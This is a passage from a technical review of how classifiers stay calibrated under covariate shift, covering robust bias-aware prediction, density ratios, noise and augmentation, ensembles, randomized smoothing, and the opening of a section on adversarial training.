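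As in ADA, the problem is convex and the gradient for θ is the difference between two feature averages. Here, one average uses the true labels and the other uses the classifier's own predictions. Both averages cover only source inputs, so training needs no labels for target inputs.

### The contrast with importance weighting

The usual remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting, which the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced in 2000. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) still describes it as widely adopted. The method multiplies the loss on each training example by P_trg(x)/P_src(x), the inverse of r(x), so examples typical of the target count for more. This finds the classifier with the lowest target loss if data is unlimited and every target input can also occur in training. When data is limited, a few heavily weighted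 examples can determine the result.

Suppose a developer has 100 labelled images of dim shapes, 90 taken by day and 10 at night, to train a classifier for a car that will encounter 10% of such shapes by day and 90% at night. In both conditions, 80% of such shapes are pedestrians. The sample matches this rate by day, with 72 pedestrians in 90 images, but by chance all 10 night images show pedestrians, which happens about 11% of the time. The classifier's only feature is the label itself, so ordinary training gives every shape the same probability of being a pedestrian.

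| Method | Confidence by day | Confidence at night | Expected loss at night (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Importance weighting | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.15 |
| Robust bias-aware | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

The ten night images have a weight of 9 each and the day images 1/9 each, so the night images make up 90% of the total weight. This weighting leads to a confidence of 0.98 and a higher loss than guessing by coin toss. The robust classifier avoids this mistake, but its predictions at night give almost no information. Ordinary training does best because it treats day and night alike, which happens to be right in this example.

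Mathematical guarantees for importance weighting require the average weight over target inputs to be finite. Liu and Ziebart point out that this condition fails when the target distribution has fatter tails than the source. For two normal distributions with the same mean, the average is infinite if the target's variance is at least twice the source's.

They also proved that importance weighting is a special case of their method. If a developer assumes that the reweighted training averages hold on the target, P_trg appears in both the constraint and the objective, and the density ratio cancels. In their view, the weighted classifier's confidence comes from this assumption, and a developer should make it only with some reason to believe it.

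### Tests on biased samples

Liu and Ziebart tested the classifier on four datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection. The tasks were to tell edible from poisonous mushrooms, to rate cars as acceptable or not, to say whether X had won a game of tic-tac-toe, and to predict recommendations for nursery places. The datasets had between 958 and 12,960 examples. From each one, Liu and Ziebart drew 50 pairs of samples, with a biased sample for training and an unbiased one for testing. They created the bias by selecting examples with random probabilities that depended on the inputs but not the labels.

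The robust classifier had an average loss of less than 1 bit on all four datasets, a statistically significant improvement on a uniform guess. On the first three, ordinary and importance-weighted logistic regression were both significantly worse than a uniform guess. Both did better than the robust classifier on the fourth, the nursery data, where patterns in the biased samples did carry over to the target. Even on the car data, importance weighting had a lower loss than the robust classifier in some of the 50 draws, but a much higher one in many others.

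The two competing classifiers needed heavy regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and without it their losses were often extremely high. Enough regularisation drives any of these classifiers to a uniform guess, so a loss near 1 bit is easy to reach. A developer without target labels also cannot tell how much regularisation to apply. The robust classifier needed only a mild penalty. This is good evidence that it avoids disastrous overconfidence under a known shift. However, the tests used log loss, which combines accuracy and calibration in one number, and a classifier that is rarely confident can do well on it.

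### Environments that the developer did not foresee

The formula contains P_trg(x), so the developer must know or estimate the distribution of inputs the classifier will receive. Liu and Ziebart note that large amounts of unlabelled data often make this possible. For example, a developer who expects rainy nights can photograph some without labelling the images. But Davey wrote of caution in new environments, and a developer cannot collect data for conditions that nobody has anticipated.

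On such inputs the classifier can be worse than an ordinary one, because its confidence becomes extreme where the target density vanishes. Suppose a single number x measures how dark an image is, and that x follows a bell curve centered on 0 in the training images and on 2 in the expected target images, both with a standard deviation of 1. The density ratio r is then exp(2 − 2x). At x = 3, darker than most of the expected images, r is 0.018 and the classifier is cautious, with a score difference of 3 giving a confidence of only 0.51. An image at x = −3 has blinding glare, which is rare in the training data and almost absent from the expected images. Here r is about 2,981, so a score difference of just 0.01 becomes 30 and the classifier is virtually certain. A shift in the opposite direction from the one the developer planned for therefore makes the classifier overconfident.

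*Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2023) proposes a remedy that limits both kinds of weight. It multiplies class scores by α(x) = min(C·r(x), 1) and weights training examples by β(x) = min(1/r(x), C), where the developer chooses C. Because α never exceeds 1, the glare no longer inflates the scores. Once the classifier has learned its weights θ, α changes its confidence but not its most likely class. Segovia-Martín and colleagues report better classification on synthetic and real data. But α is exactly 1 for the glare, so the method leaves the scores there unscaled, which removes the artificial certainty but adds no caution.

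### Estimating the ratio

Even for a shift that the developer expects, someone has to estimate r(x), which Liu and Ziebart left as a separate problem. Estimating the source and target densities separately and dividing one by the other works badly for images, which consist of thousands of numbers. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes how researchers came to prefer estimating the ratio directly. A common method is to train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal numbers of each, r(x) = s/(1 − s), where s is the probability that x came from the source.

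*KMM-CP* (2026) proves that where source data are scarce, a tiny error in the estimated probability causes a huge error in the importance weight. Suppose the true s for an input is 0.01 and the second classifier estimates 0.001. The importance weight jumps from 99 to 999. With a score difference of 3, the same error moves the robust classifier's confidence only from 0.508 to 0.501. The robust classifier has trouble instead where target data are scarce and r becomes large.

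In *Robust Classification under Covariate Shift with Application to Active Learning*, a 2016 summary of her research, Liu planned to find out what the method requires of the density ratio. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses much the same question for importance weighting: how good an approximation has to be to replace the true ratio. *Anytime PAC-Bayes* mentions a technique called telescoping, which can be used when two distributions are very far apart and avoids estimating the whole ratio in a single step. All this work makes the ratio more reliable for a target that the developer can sample.

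### Reducing excessive doubt

The robust classifier's other weakness is that its predictions depend heavily on the choice of features. In the example with the dim shapes, the adversary's labels had to give the single feature a certain average over the training data. The adversary met this requirement through the labels of daytime images, which are rare in the target data, so it could make the night labels almost random. A second feature that counted only night labels would prevent this, but it would push the night confidence to 1, because all ten night images show pedestrians.

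Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017), in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*, used kernels to add features. A kernel measures how similar two examples are, as if comparing them on a very large set of features, but without computing each feature. On an artificial problem, going from simple features to products of up to three inputs cut the log loss from 0.74 to 0.53 bits and the average entropy of the predictions from 0.93 to 0.73. They then compared methods on six tasks with shifted inputs. The table gives log loss in bits, with the loss for a uniform guess calculated from the number of classes they list.

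| Task | Uniform guess | Robust, kernel | Robust, simple features | Importance weighting, kernel | Importance weighting, simple features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2.00 | 1.92 | 1.94 | 87.69 | 4.94 |
| Segment | 2.81 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 83.75 | 4.01 |
| Sat | 2.81 | 2.44 | 2.57 | 111.57 | 8.95 |
| Abalone | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 6.91 | 2.09 |
| Digits, 7 or 9 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
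| Digits, 3 or 8 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

Extra features made importance weighting severely overconfident on the first three tasks, while the robust classifier's loss was never noticeably higher than that of a uniform guess, but not much lower either. The kernel version did no better than guessing on the Abalone shellfish dataset. Its accuracy on Vehicle was 38%, compared with 25% for chance.

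In the digit tasks, which are the closest to noisy images, Liu and colleagues trained on clean handwritten digits and added random noise only to the test images. With simple features, the robust classifier identified 87% of the 3s and 8s correctly, compared with 75% for ordinary logistic regression. With kernels, the figures were 88% and 86%. The density ratio changes which weights the classifier learns, so it can improve accuracy as well as confidence.

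Excessive doubt gets worse when inputs have many features. Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, admit that the original classifier can then produce nearly uniform predictions. The ratio for a whole input is tiny if any part of it has changed, even if the rest is familiar. They therefore divided the features into groups, or views, each with its own ratio. Suppose the colours in an image change at night but the shapes hardly do, and that shape contributes 2 and colour 1 to a score difference of 3. With a ratio of 0.1 for the whole image, the original classifier's confidence is 0.57. If the shape score is instead multiplied by its own ratio, say 0.9, and the colour score still by 0.1, the difference becomes 1.9 and the confidence 0.87.

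The experiments used documents in several languages, with six topics to choose from. In one test, the classifiers trained on English and French versions and were then tested on German and French ones. A uniform guess has a loss of 2.58 bits. Ordinary logistic regression had a loss of 11.04 bits, the original robust classifier 2.44 and the version with views 1.88. On a dataset called Spam, the original had a loss of 1.80 bits and the version with views 0.85. If Spam has two classes, as its name suggests, a uniform guess would have a loss of only 1 bit. The original did much worse than that, so its guarantee can fail in practice when the statistics or the ratio are inaccurate.

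The same work replaced log loss with the plain error rate. The resulting classifier correctly labeled 75.7% of the Spam examples, compared with 71.1% for an adversarial classifier that ignored the shift, but the gain on the other three datasets was less than two percentage points. Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, added a penalty to the game for treating groups unequally when the inputs shift, for example when the mix of loan applicants changes.

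### A version for photographs

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Uncertainty Calibration under Domain Shift*, applied the method to deep networks. One network classifies the image, another estimates whether it came from the source or the target, and the two are trained together. The second network's output gives the ratio that multiplies the first network's class scores. Training requires target images but not their labels.

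The models were trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNetV2, a newer collection of similar photographs. The test images were grouped by how often people agreed that the image matched its label. For the images with the least agreement, the expected calibration error was 0.269 with ordinary training, 0.262 with temperature scaling and 0.013 with the density ratio. For those with the most agreement, the figures were 0.032, 0.025 and 0.002. The estimated density ratio also tended to be lower for images that people found hard. On three other collections with larger shifts, such as from synthetic pictures to real ones, the method was better calibrated than the other methods but tended to be underconfident.

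These are the most direct measurements of calibration for any version of the method, and they are impressive, but they do not quite confirm the original theory. The second network also learns from the classification loss, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its output need not match the true density ratio. Their estimates of the ratio generally lay between 0.1 and 10. If the ratio never fell below 0.1, an image with a score difference of 30 would still get a confidence of 0.95, however strange it was. With any fixed lower limit on the ratio, confidence could still approach 1 far from the data.

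More reliable confidence estimates helped with self-training, in which a network labels target images and then trains on the labels it assigned with the most confidence. If those labels are wrong, training reinforces the network's mistakes. When Wang and colleagues added the density ratio to an existing self-training method, accuracy on a collection of real photographs rose from 59.6% to 69.4%. The network had started with only 4,000 labelled images from another collection.

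### When the system chooses its own target

The need to know the target distribution in advance is less of a problem in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples from a large pool people should label. The chosen examples are not typical of the pool, so there is a covariate shift, but the developer can estimate the target distribution from the whole pool. Liu, Reyzin and Ziebart (2015), in *Shift-Pessimistic Active Learning Using Robust Bias-Aware Prediction*, observed that existing methods assume unlabelled examples follow the patterns already learned. Such methods rarely select the examples whose labels would prove those patterns wrong. Assuming the worst about unknown labels brings the classifier's uncertainty closer to its real error, which makes that uncertainty a better guide to which labels to request. They report gains on two-class tasks. In a talk, Ziebart (2017)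 still listed effective active learning in high dimensions as an open question.

A robot that plans its own practice runs is in a similar position. *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2019) considers a drone that has to learn to land quickly. Air behaves in complicated ways near the ground, and the drone can learn about fast landings only by attempting them, which risks a crash. The target inputs are the positions and speeds along a landing path that the planner proposes, so the planner can calculate them.

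The method predicts the unknown force on the drone, which is a number, so it uses a bell curve instead of class probabilities. Where the density ratio is zero, the prediction reverts to a wide curve that the developer set beforehand. For each path in a fixed pool, the planner finds the largest predicted standard deviation σ along the path, multiplies it by a constant β to bound the error, and works out how far the drone could stray. It discards every path on which the drone might hit the ground too fast, flies the quickest of the rest, adds the new data to the training set and repeats the process.

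In simulation, the drone began with slow landings and progressed to faster ones without exceeding the speed limit at touchdown. Its landing times became shorter than those achieved with planners that used Gaussian processes, the standard tool for this task. The simulator's aerodynamics came from a network trained on real flights. A second simulation, of a pendulum in the wind, gave similar results. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems* (2020) later built the same kind of regression into a trajectory-planning method.

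Here low confidence does lead to safer action, because the planner has a rule that slows the landing when σ is large. But the safety margin is thinner than the theory suggests. Liu and colleagues proved an error bound but found it hard to evaluate, so they used β × σ instead, with β = 1 for the drone and 0.5 for the pendulum. A normally distributed error exceeds one standard deviation 32% of the time and half a standard deviation 62% of the time. Using the largest σ on the whole path adds some margin at the other points, but at the most uncertain point errors can still exceed β × σ quite often.

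## Random noise on the inputs

Unlike estimating a density ratio, adding random noise to the training inputs requires no data from the conditions where the predictor will be used. The developer adds a small random number to each pixel of every training image and leaves the label unchanged. The numbers usually come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the developer draws new ones each time an image is used in training.

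By the early 1990s, experiments had shown that adding random noise to training inputs could make neural networks more accurate on new data. Bishop (1995) explained what small amounts of noise do to a predictor in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*.

### How noise flattens a predictor

Let f(x) be the prediction for an input x, t the correct answer, and ε the noise. If the noise is small, the prediction for the noisy input is approximately

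f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε·∇f(x) + ½ εᵀHε

The gradient ∇f(x) measures how quickly the output changes in each input direction, and H holds the second derivatives, which measure curvature. Bishop put this expression into the squared error and averaged over the noise. Terms with a single ε cancel, because positive and negative noise are equally likely. The result is

E[(f(x + ε) − t)²] ≈ (f(x) − t)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖² + σ²(f(x) − t)∇²f(x)

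where ∇²f is the sum of the second derivatives in each input direction. The last term is awkward because it can be negative. Bishop showed that it is negligible for the predictor that minimises the loss. A flexible enough predictor outputs almost exactly the average correct answer for each input, so its errors f(x) − t average out to nearly zero, even if single errors are large. Training with noise is therefore equivalent to training without it and adding a penalty of about σ²‖∇f(x)‖² to the loss. The penalty discourages steep functions, and a developer can compute it directly instead of adding noise.

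Suppose the correct answer is always t = 2x, the inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the predictor is a straight line, f(x) = wx. Adding noise of variance 0.25 to the inputs makes the average squared error (2 − w)² + 0.25w². This is lowest at w = 2/1.25 = 1.6, so the noise reduces the slope from 2 to 1.6. The flatter line is slightly less accurate on clean inputs, with an average squared error of 0.16 instead of 0. It is more accurate on inputs with the same noise as in training, with an error of 0.80 instead of 1.00.

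For a straight line, the penalty is the same as in ridge regression, which penalises the square of each weight. Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, reach a similar result for a simplified neural network. As the number of noisy copies grows, the effect of Gaussian noise approaches that of a ridge penalty that penalises some directions more than others.

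For cross-entropy loss, Bishop derived a different penalty. Let p be the probability of one of two classes, and suppose the network computes it from a score s with the sigmoid function, the two-class version of softmax. Bishop's penalty then simplifies to

½ σ² p(1 − p) ‖∇s(x)‖²

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% confident. Small noise therefore penalises a steep score about 25 times more heavily at the boundary between the classes than at an input the classifier is 99% sure about.

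### Confidence beyond the training data

Lowering the slope from 2 to 1.6 reduces every prediction by 20%, whether the input is near the data or far from it. The prediction falls from 6 to 4.8 at x = 3 and from 200 to 160 at x = 100, and it still grows without limit as x increases.

The same happens to a classifier, even with unlimited training data and large amounts of noise. Suppose that dogs have the value 1 on some feature and cats have the value −1, that the two are equally common, and that the developer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the feature. The best possible classifier learns the probability that a noisy value z comes from a dog, which is 1/(1 + exp(−2z/σ²)). With σ = 1, its confidence in "dog" is 0.50 at z = 0, 0.88 at z = 1 and 0.99995 at z = 5. Doubling σ lowers the confidence at z = 1 to 0.62, but it still reaches 0.99995 at z = 20. Noise creates doubt only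 in the region between dogs and cats, where noisy examples of both occur. A value of 20 is very unlikely to come from a dog, but it is far less likely to come from a cat, so the classifier confidently answers "dog". Since even the best possible classifier does this, the growth in confidence isn't specific to ReLU networks.

Keeping the label also makes the function flat near the training data, an effect that Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, attribute to the gradient penalty. If a classifier is 99% sure that a photograph shows a dog, it will also be about 99% sure when the photograph is slightly strange, which makes it more robust but less cautious.

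Gaussian noise also covers few of the ways in which real photographs differ. Photographs occupy only a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values. If it could change naturally in 30 directions, such as a dog turning its head or the light dimming, only about 1% of the noise's squared length would lie along those directions on average, and the rest would look like static.

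Jacobsen and colleagues therefore move each training example along the surface. Their simplest method projects the noise onto the plane that touches the surface at that point, and they show that it penalises only the part of the gradient that lies along the surface. Their other methods follow a curve or a random walk on the surface. On strongly curved shapes in three dimensions, such as a rolled-up sheet, moving examples along the surface gave better predictions than adding ordinary Gaussian noise. This is a sensible way to make a predictor more accurate, but it keeps the noisy examples closer to the familiar data, so it trains the predictor even less on unfamiliar ones.

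Noise on a network's weights, rather than its inputs, can produce uncertainty that increases with distance. Yuan, Li and Kuruoglu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification With Noise Injection in Neural Networks*, leave such noise on after training, run each input through the network many times and use the variance of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. In the straight-line example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the slope would spread the outputs by 0.1 at x = 1 and by 10 at x = 100, while input noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would spread them by 0.8 at both points. If the sign of the output determined the class, however, every run at x = 100 would still give the same class, because the outputs would cluster around 160, far above zero.

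### From one kind of noise to another

Training on noisy images could still help with images that are only moderately unusual, such as photographs taken in fog. In an early test with discouraging results, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared networks with people at sorting degraded photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair. People did better than standard networks on most kinds of degradation. When the photographs contained heavy noise, one network answered "bottle" almost every time.

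Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on degraded images. Each network outperformed the human participants on the type of degradation it was trained on, usually by a wide margin, but training on one kind of noise did not carry over to another. Uniform noise adds a random amount to each pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

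Training on a wider variety of degradations did not solve the problem. Two further networks were each trained on every degradation in the set except one of these two kinds of noise. They were right 11% to 14% of the time on the noise left out of their training, compared with about 6% by chance and over 70% for a network trained on that noise. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that nobody could train on every possible degradation, because the number is unlimited. Their experiments measured accuracy, not confidence, but they are evidence against the idea that training on noise makes a network cautious about unfamiliar inputs in general.

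AugMix, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced soon afterwards, generates much more varied images. It applies several operations to a photograph, such as a rotation and a change of contrast, and blends the results with the original. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, give the formula as

x̃ = m·x + (1 − m)·Σᵢ wᵢ opᵢ(x)

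where the weights wᵢ sum to one and the algorithm draws both them and m at random. With m = 0.4 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the training image is 40% the original photograph, 30% the first altered version, 18% the second and 12% the third. The label stays the same. An extra loss term penalises the network for giving different probabilities to different versions of one photograph. This term is zero if the network gives every version a probability of 0.99, whether or not the answer is right, so it rewards consistency and not doubt.

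### Comparing places to put the noise

Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Noise*, made the broadest comparison of methods. They added noise to the inputs, the labels or both, and to the outputs of internal units, the weights, the gradients and the model between rounds of training. The tasks included classifying images, predicting age from a face, sorting text and making predictions from tables of data. They tuned each method's settings over 50 trials.

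On familiar images, nearly every kind of noise reduced classification errors. AugMix and weak augmentation (random crops and mirror images) worked best. On CIFAR-10, they at best halved the error rate and cut expected calibration error (ECE) to a half or a third. Plain Gaussian noise on the inputs was among the most useful methods for predicting numbers from tables, but not for images.

Ferianc and colleagues then tested the image classifiers on 19 corruptions, including snow, fog and blur, at five levels of severity. The gains in accuracy persisted, but ECE generally did not improve. AugMix was an exception on CIFAR-10, where it cut ECE to a third of its value without noise. Dropout, which switches off internal units at random during training, and Gaussian noise on the weights or internal units each made ECE a few percentage points worse on these images.

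Developers who choose a method by its results on familiar images can easily pick the wrong one for calibration on corrupted images. Ferianc and colleagues ranked the methods on both kinds of images and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across the image classification tasks, tau averaged 0.86 for error rate but only 0.50 for expected calibration error (ECE). This means that, for any two methods, the one with fewer errors on familiar images would also have fewer on corrupted images about 93% of the time. The one with lower ECE on familiar images would also have lower ECE on corrupted images only about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

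AugMix's operations might resemble the test corruptions, so Ferianc and colleagues also tested it on black-and-white sketches of the same objects. AugMix ranked about as well there, which suggests that varied noise carries over to new conditions better than the single kinds that Geirhos and colleagues tried. The results on tables deserve more suspicion because some of the training noise resembled the test noise. To shift the test data, Ferianc and colleagues added Gaussian or uniform noise to the inputs, multiplied the inputs by such noise, or set some of them to zero. Three of the most successful methods for predicting numbers were Gaussian noise on the inputs, dropout, and a variant of dropout that switches off connections. Gaussian noise closely matches the test, and the other two also set values to zero, although inside the network.

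### Traffic signs in snow and rain

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, measured both accuracy and calibration on a task closer to driving. They trained a small network on 19,610 clear images of 14 types of traffic sign and tested it in snow and rain at five levels of severity. One training method was AugMix, and another added a random amount of snow or rain to each training image using a generator, a second network that had learned from data how weather alters an image. In a worst-case version, they chose the weather adversarially to raise the first network's loss.

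In the heaviest snow, ordinary training gave an accuracy below 70% and an ECE above 30%. AugMix did worse, with about 55% accuracy and an ECE of 32%. Training on randomly generated snow raised accuracy to 76.1% and lowered ECE to around 20%. The results for the heaviest rain were as follows.

| Training method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Accuracy plus ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.9 | over 30 | about 88 or more |
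| AugMix | 29.7 | 54.6 | 84.3 |
| Random generated rain | 59.2 | 20 to 22 | 79 to 81 |
| Worst-case generated rain | 62.8 | 20.6 | 83.4 |

The last column is useful because a network that is overconfident at every level of confidence has an average confidence equal to its accuracy plus its ECE. It seems likely that these networks were overconfident throughout in such heavy rain. If so, the AugMix network was about 84% confident on average but got fewer than a third of the signs right. Random generated rain barely changed accuracy compared with ordinary training, but it lowered average confidence by at least seven points. This is evidence that random noise can reduce confidence when conditions change, though the network was still some 20 points too confident.

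For randomly generated snow, however, the same calculation implies an average confidence of about 96%. The network was better calibrated mainly because it recognised more signs, and its confidence was little help in identifying the one sign in four that it got wrong.

The generator had already learned what snow and rain look like, so its success is evidence only about conditions the developer foresaw. AugMix did not have this information, and the set-up may also have weakened its results. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues replaced its consistency term with an ordinary loss on the altered images, and their classifier had only two convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns). They acknowledge that using one dataset, two kinds of weather and a simple network limits the conclusions.

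Heavier noise in training wasn't always better. Networks trained with milder generated rain did best in the heaviest rain, with accuracies of 66.1% when the training rain was random and 70.2% when it was worst-case. That difference in accuracy was statistically significant, but the difference in ECE was not. In the heaviest snow, no difference between the random and worst-case versions was significant. Training with random weather took much less computation, because choosing the worst case required ten rounds of computation for each batch of images.

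In larger networks, much of the progress on corrupted images has come from methods other than adding random noise to the inputs. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet. The score is an average error rate relative to that of an older network, so lower is better. A standard ResNet-50 image classifier scores 76.7. AugMix reduces this to 72.8, and a modern training recipe that includes stronger augmentation reduces it to 66.5. ConvNeXt, a newer design trained with such a recipe, scores 53.6.

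Yang and colleagues' own method works on the network's internal features. They found that features in later layers are less stable under noise and fog than those in early layers. Between rounds of training, their method compares the network's responses to clean and corrupted images, keeps the filters whose responses change least, and replaces the others with flipped or rearranged copies of those it kept. This lowers the ResNet-50 score to 72.4, or to 68.1 when combined with AugMix, but reduces accuracy on clean images by about one percentage point. All these scores measure accuracy, not calibration.

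### Too much doubt in ensembles

Some augmentation methods lower confidence directly because they alter the label along with the image. Mixup, for example, blends two training examples. An image that is 70% dog and 30% cat gets a target of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat", so the network learns to give less extreme probabilities.

An ensemble also lowers confidence, because it averages the probabilities from several networks, which tend to disagree about hard images. Mixup and ensembles each reduce overconfidence on their own, but Wen and colleagues found that combining them made calibration on familiar images worse, even though Mixup raised accuracy. They tested three types of ensemble on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. The individual networks had already become slightly underconfident with Mixup, and averaging their probabilities lowered confidence further.

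The table shows the ECE, in per cent, of ensembles of four networks trained with AugMix. The last row shows Wen and colleagues' remedy, which applies Mixup only to classes on which the ensemble is currently overconfident.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 1.02 | 2.6 | 2.96 | 7.1 |
| AugMix and Mixup | 1.71 | 2.8 | 4.19 | 4.8 |
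| AugMix and selective Mixup | 0.45 | 2.4 | 2.35 | 4.4 |

AugMix does not cause the problem, because it leaves labels unchanged. On CIFAR-100, adding Mixup worsened calibration on clean images, where the ensemble was only slightly overconfident, and improved it on corrupted images, where the ensemble was much more overconfident. Ferianc and colleagues found that Mixup also helped the calibration of single networks much more on corrupted images than on familiar ones. Mixup seems to work here by lowering confidence generally, rather than by helping the model recognise that conditions have changed.

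An experiment by Wen and colleagues with artificial data suggests the opposite. They trained ensembles on five clusters of points and mapped their confidence across the whole space. The ordinary ensemble was extremely confident almost everywhere except at the boundaries between classes, while the Mixup ensemble was confident only in small areas around the clusters. Wen and colleagues treated this as excessive underconfidence, but a cautious predictor should behave much like this far from its training data. However, five clusters of points are much simpler than photographs, and Mixup's effect comes from the altered labels, not from noise on the inputs alone.

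Augmentation and ensembles can also work well together without altering the labels. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) trains each network in the ensemble on a different kind of augmentation, along with some unaltered images. It reports better accuracy and calibration on both familiar and out-of-distribution data. A plausible reason is that networks trained differently disagree more when an image is unfamiliar, which lowers the ensemble's confidence where it should be low.

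### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing adds noise during prediction as well as training, and includes a way for the classifier to abstain. Ferianc and colleagues credit Cohen and co-workers with showing in 2019 that it makes a classifier robust to small changes in an image, as measured by the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values).

The developer trains a classifier on images with added Gaussian noise. To classify a new image, the system makes many noisy copies, perhaps 1,000, classifies each one, and answers with the class that gets the most votes. If the vote is too close, the system abstains. Training on noisy images is essential because an ordinary classifier would misclassify many of the copies.

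Let p be the share of all possible noisy copies that vote for the winning class. If p is more than one half, no change to the image smaller than

r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can make another class win. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of a normal distribution lies below. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius r is 0.58. For p = 0.6, it is 0.25 and the radius is only 0.06.

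The formula comes from the worst case, in which the boundary between two classes is flat and an adversary pushes the image straight towards it. A push of length d reduces the winner's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). The share reaches one half when d equals σΦ⁻¹(p). With any other arrangement of the classes, the same push leaves the winner with at least as large a share.

A guarantee with a radius of 0.58 protects against subtle tampering but not against the larger changes caused by rain or darkness. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph alters each one by about 0.01. Brightening the whole photograph by 0.1 is a change of 5.5, nearly ten times the radius.

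The system can only estimate p, because it cannot try every possible copy. If all 100 copies it tries are classified the same way, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which guarantees a radius of 0.37. With 1,000 unanimous results, the radius rises to 0.62. The number of copies also affects abstention. If 60 of 100 copies are classified as "pedestrian" and 40 as "signpost", the lead could be due to chance, and a system that allows a 0.1% risk of choosing the wrong class will abstain. If the split is 600 to 400, the same system will answer "pedestrian", even though the image is just as ambiguous, because a lead that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who wants the system to abstain on ambiguous images would need to set a minimum for p or for the radius.

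Even a strict minimum would not catch unfamiliar objects. Suppose a classifier was trained only on pedestrians and signposts, and a ladder lies across the road. Every noisy copy still shows a ladder, so if the classifier labels ladders as signposts, it may label all 1,000 copies "signpost". The vote measures how far the image is from the boundary between the classes, not how far it is from the training data. In the example with dogs and cats, randomized smoothing therefore gives the bizarre input a stronger guarantee than an ordinary dog. The boundary is at z = 0, so with unlimited copies the guaranteed radius is 1 for an ordinary dog at z = 1 and 20 for the bizarre input at z = 20.

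Bounding boxes need a different rule because their positions are numbers, not classes. Median smoothing runs a detector on many noisy copies of an image and takes the median position of each edge. It doesn't use the average because an adversary could move that any distance by making a few copies give extreme positions. If an adversary changes the image by at most d, the new median must lie between the Φ(−d/σ) and Φ(d/σ) percentiles of the original positions. With σ = 0.25, these are the 34th and 66th percentiles for d = 0.1, and the 2nd and 98th for d = 0.5.

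For the half-hidden man, the bottom edge might jump between his waist and his feet from one noisy copy to the next. The percentiles would then be far apart, and a planner could treat the gap as a margin of error. But if the detector put a box around the litter bin in every copy, the percentiles would be almost the same, and the guarantee would give a narrow range for the wrong object. The method also requires a lot of computation for a vehicle. At 30 images a second and 1,000 copies of each, the detector would have to run 30,000 times a second.

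## Adversarial noise on the inputs

Random noise has no particular direction, so it seldom produces the small change to an image that would mislead a predictor most. Adversarial training calculates such a change for each training image, then trains the predictor on the altered image with its original label. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, give the standard objective as

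min over w of E[max over δ of L(f(x + δ; w), y)], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here w denotes the weights of the network f, δ is the change to the image x, y is the label and L is the loss. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so ε limits how much each one can change. ADA has the same min-max form, but its adversary changes the boxes, not the image.

### Finding the worst small change

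A three-pixel image, (0.6, 0.3, 0.4), shows a pedestrian. A classifier computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃, which is 0.5 for this image, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability of 0.62 for "pedestrian". The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is −(1 − 0.62) × (2, −3, 0.5), or about (−0.76, 1.13, −0.19). The usual attack moves each pixel by the same amount, ε, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. With ε = 0.1, the image becomes (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), the score falls to −0.05 and the probability to 0.49, so the classifier no longer labels the image "pedestrian". The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on this altered image.

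When an input has thousands of values, an adversary can change a linear classifier's score much more than random noise of the same size can. Suppose the classifier gives each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. An adversary that can change each value by 0.03 can move the score by 9.2. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.17.

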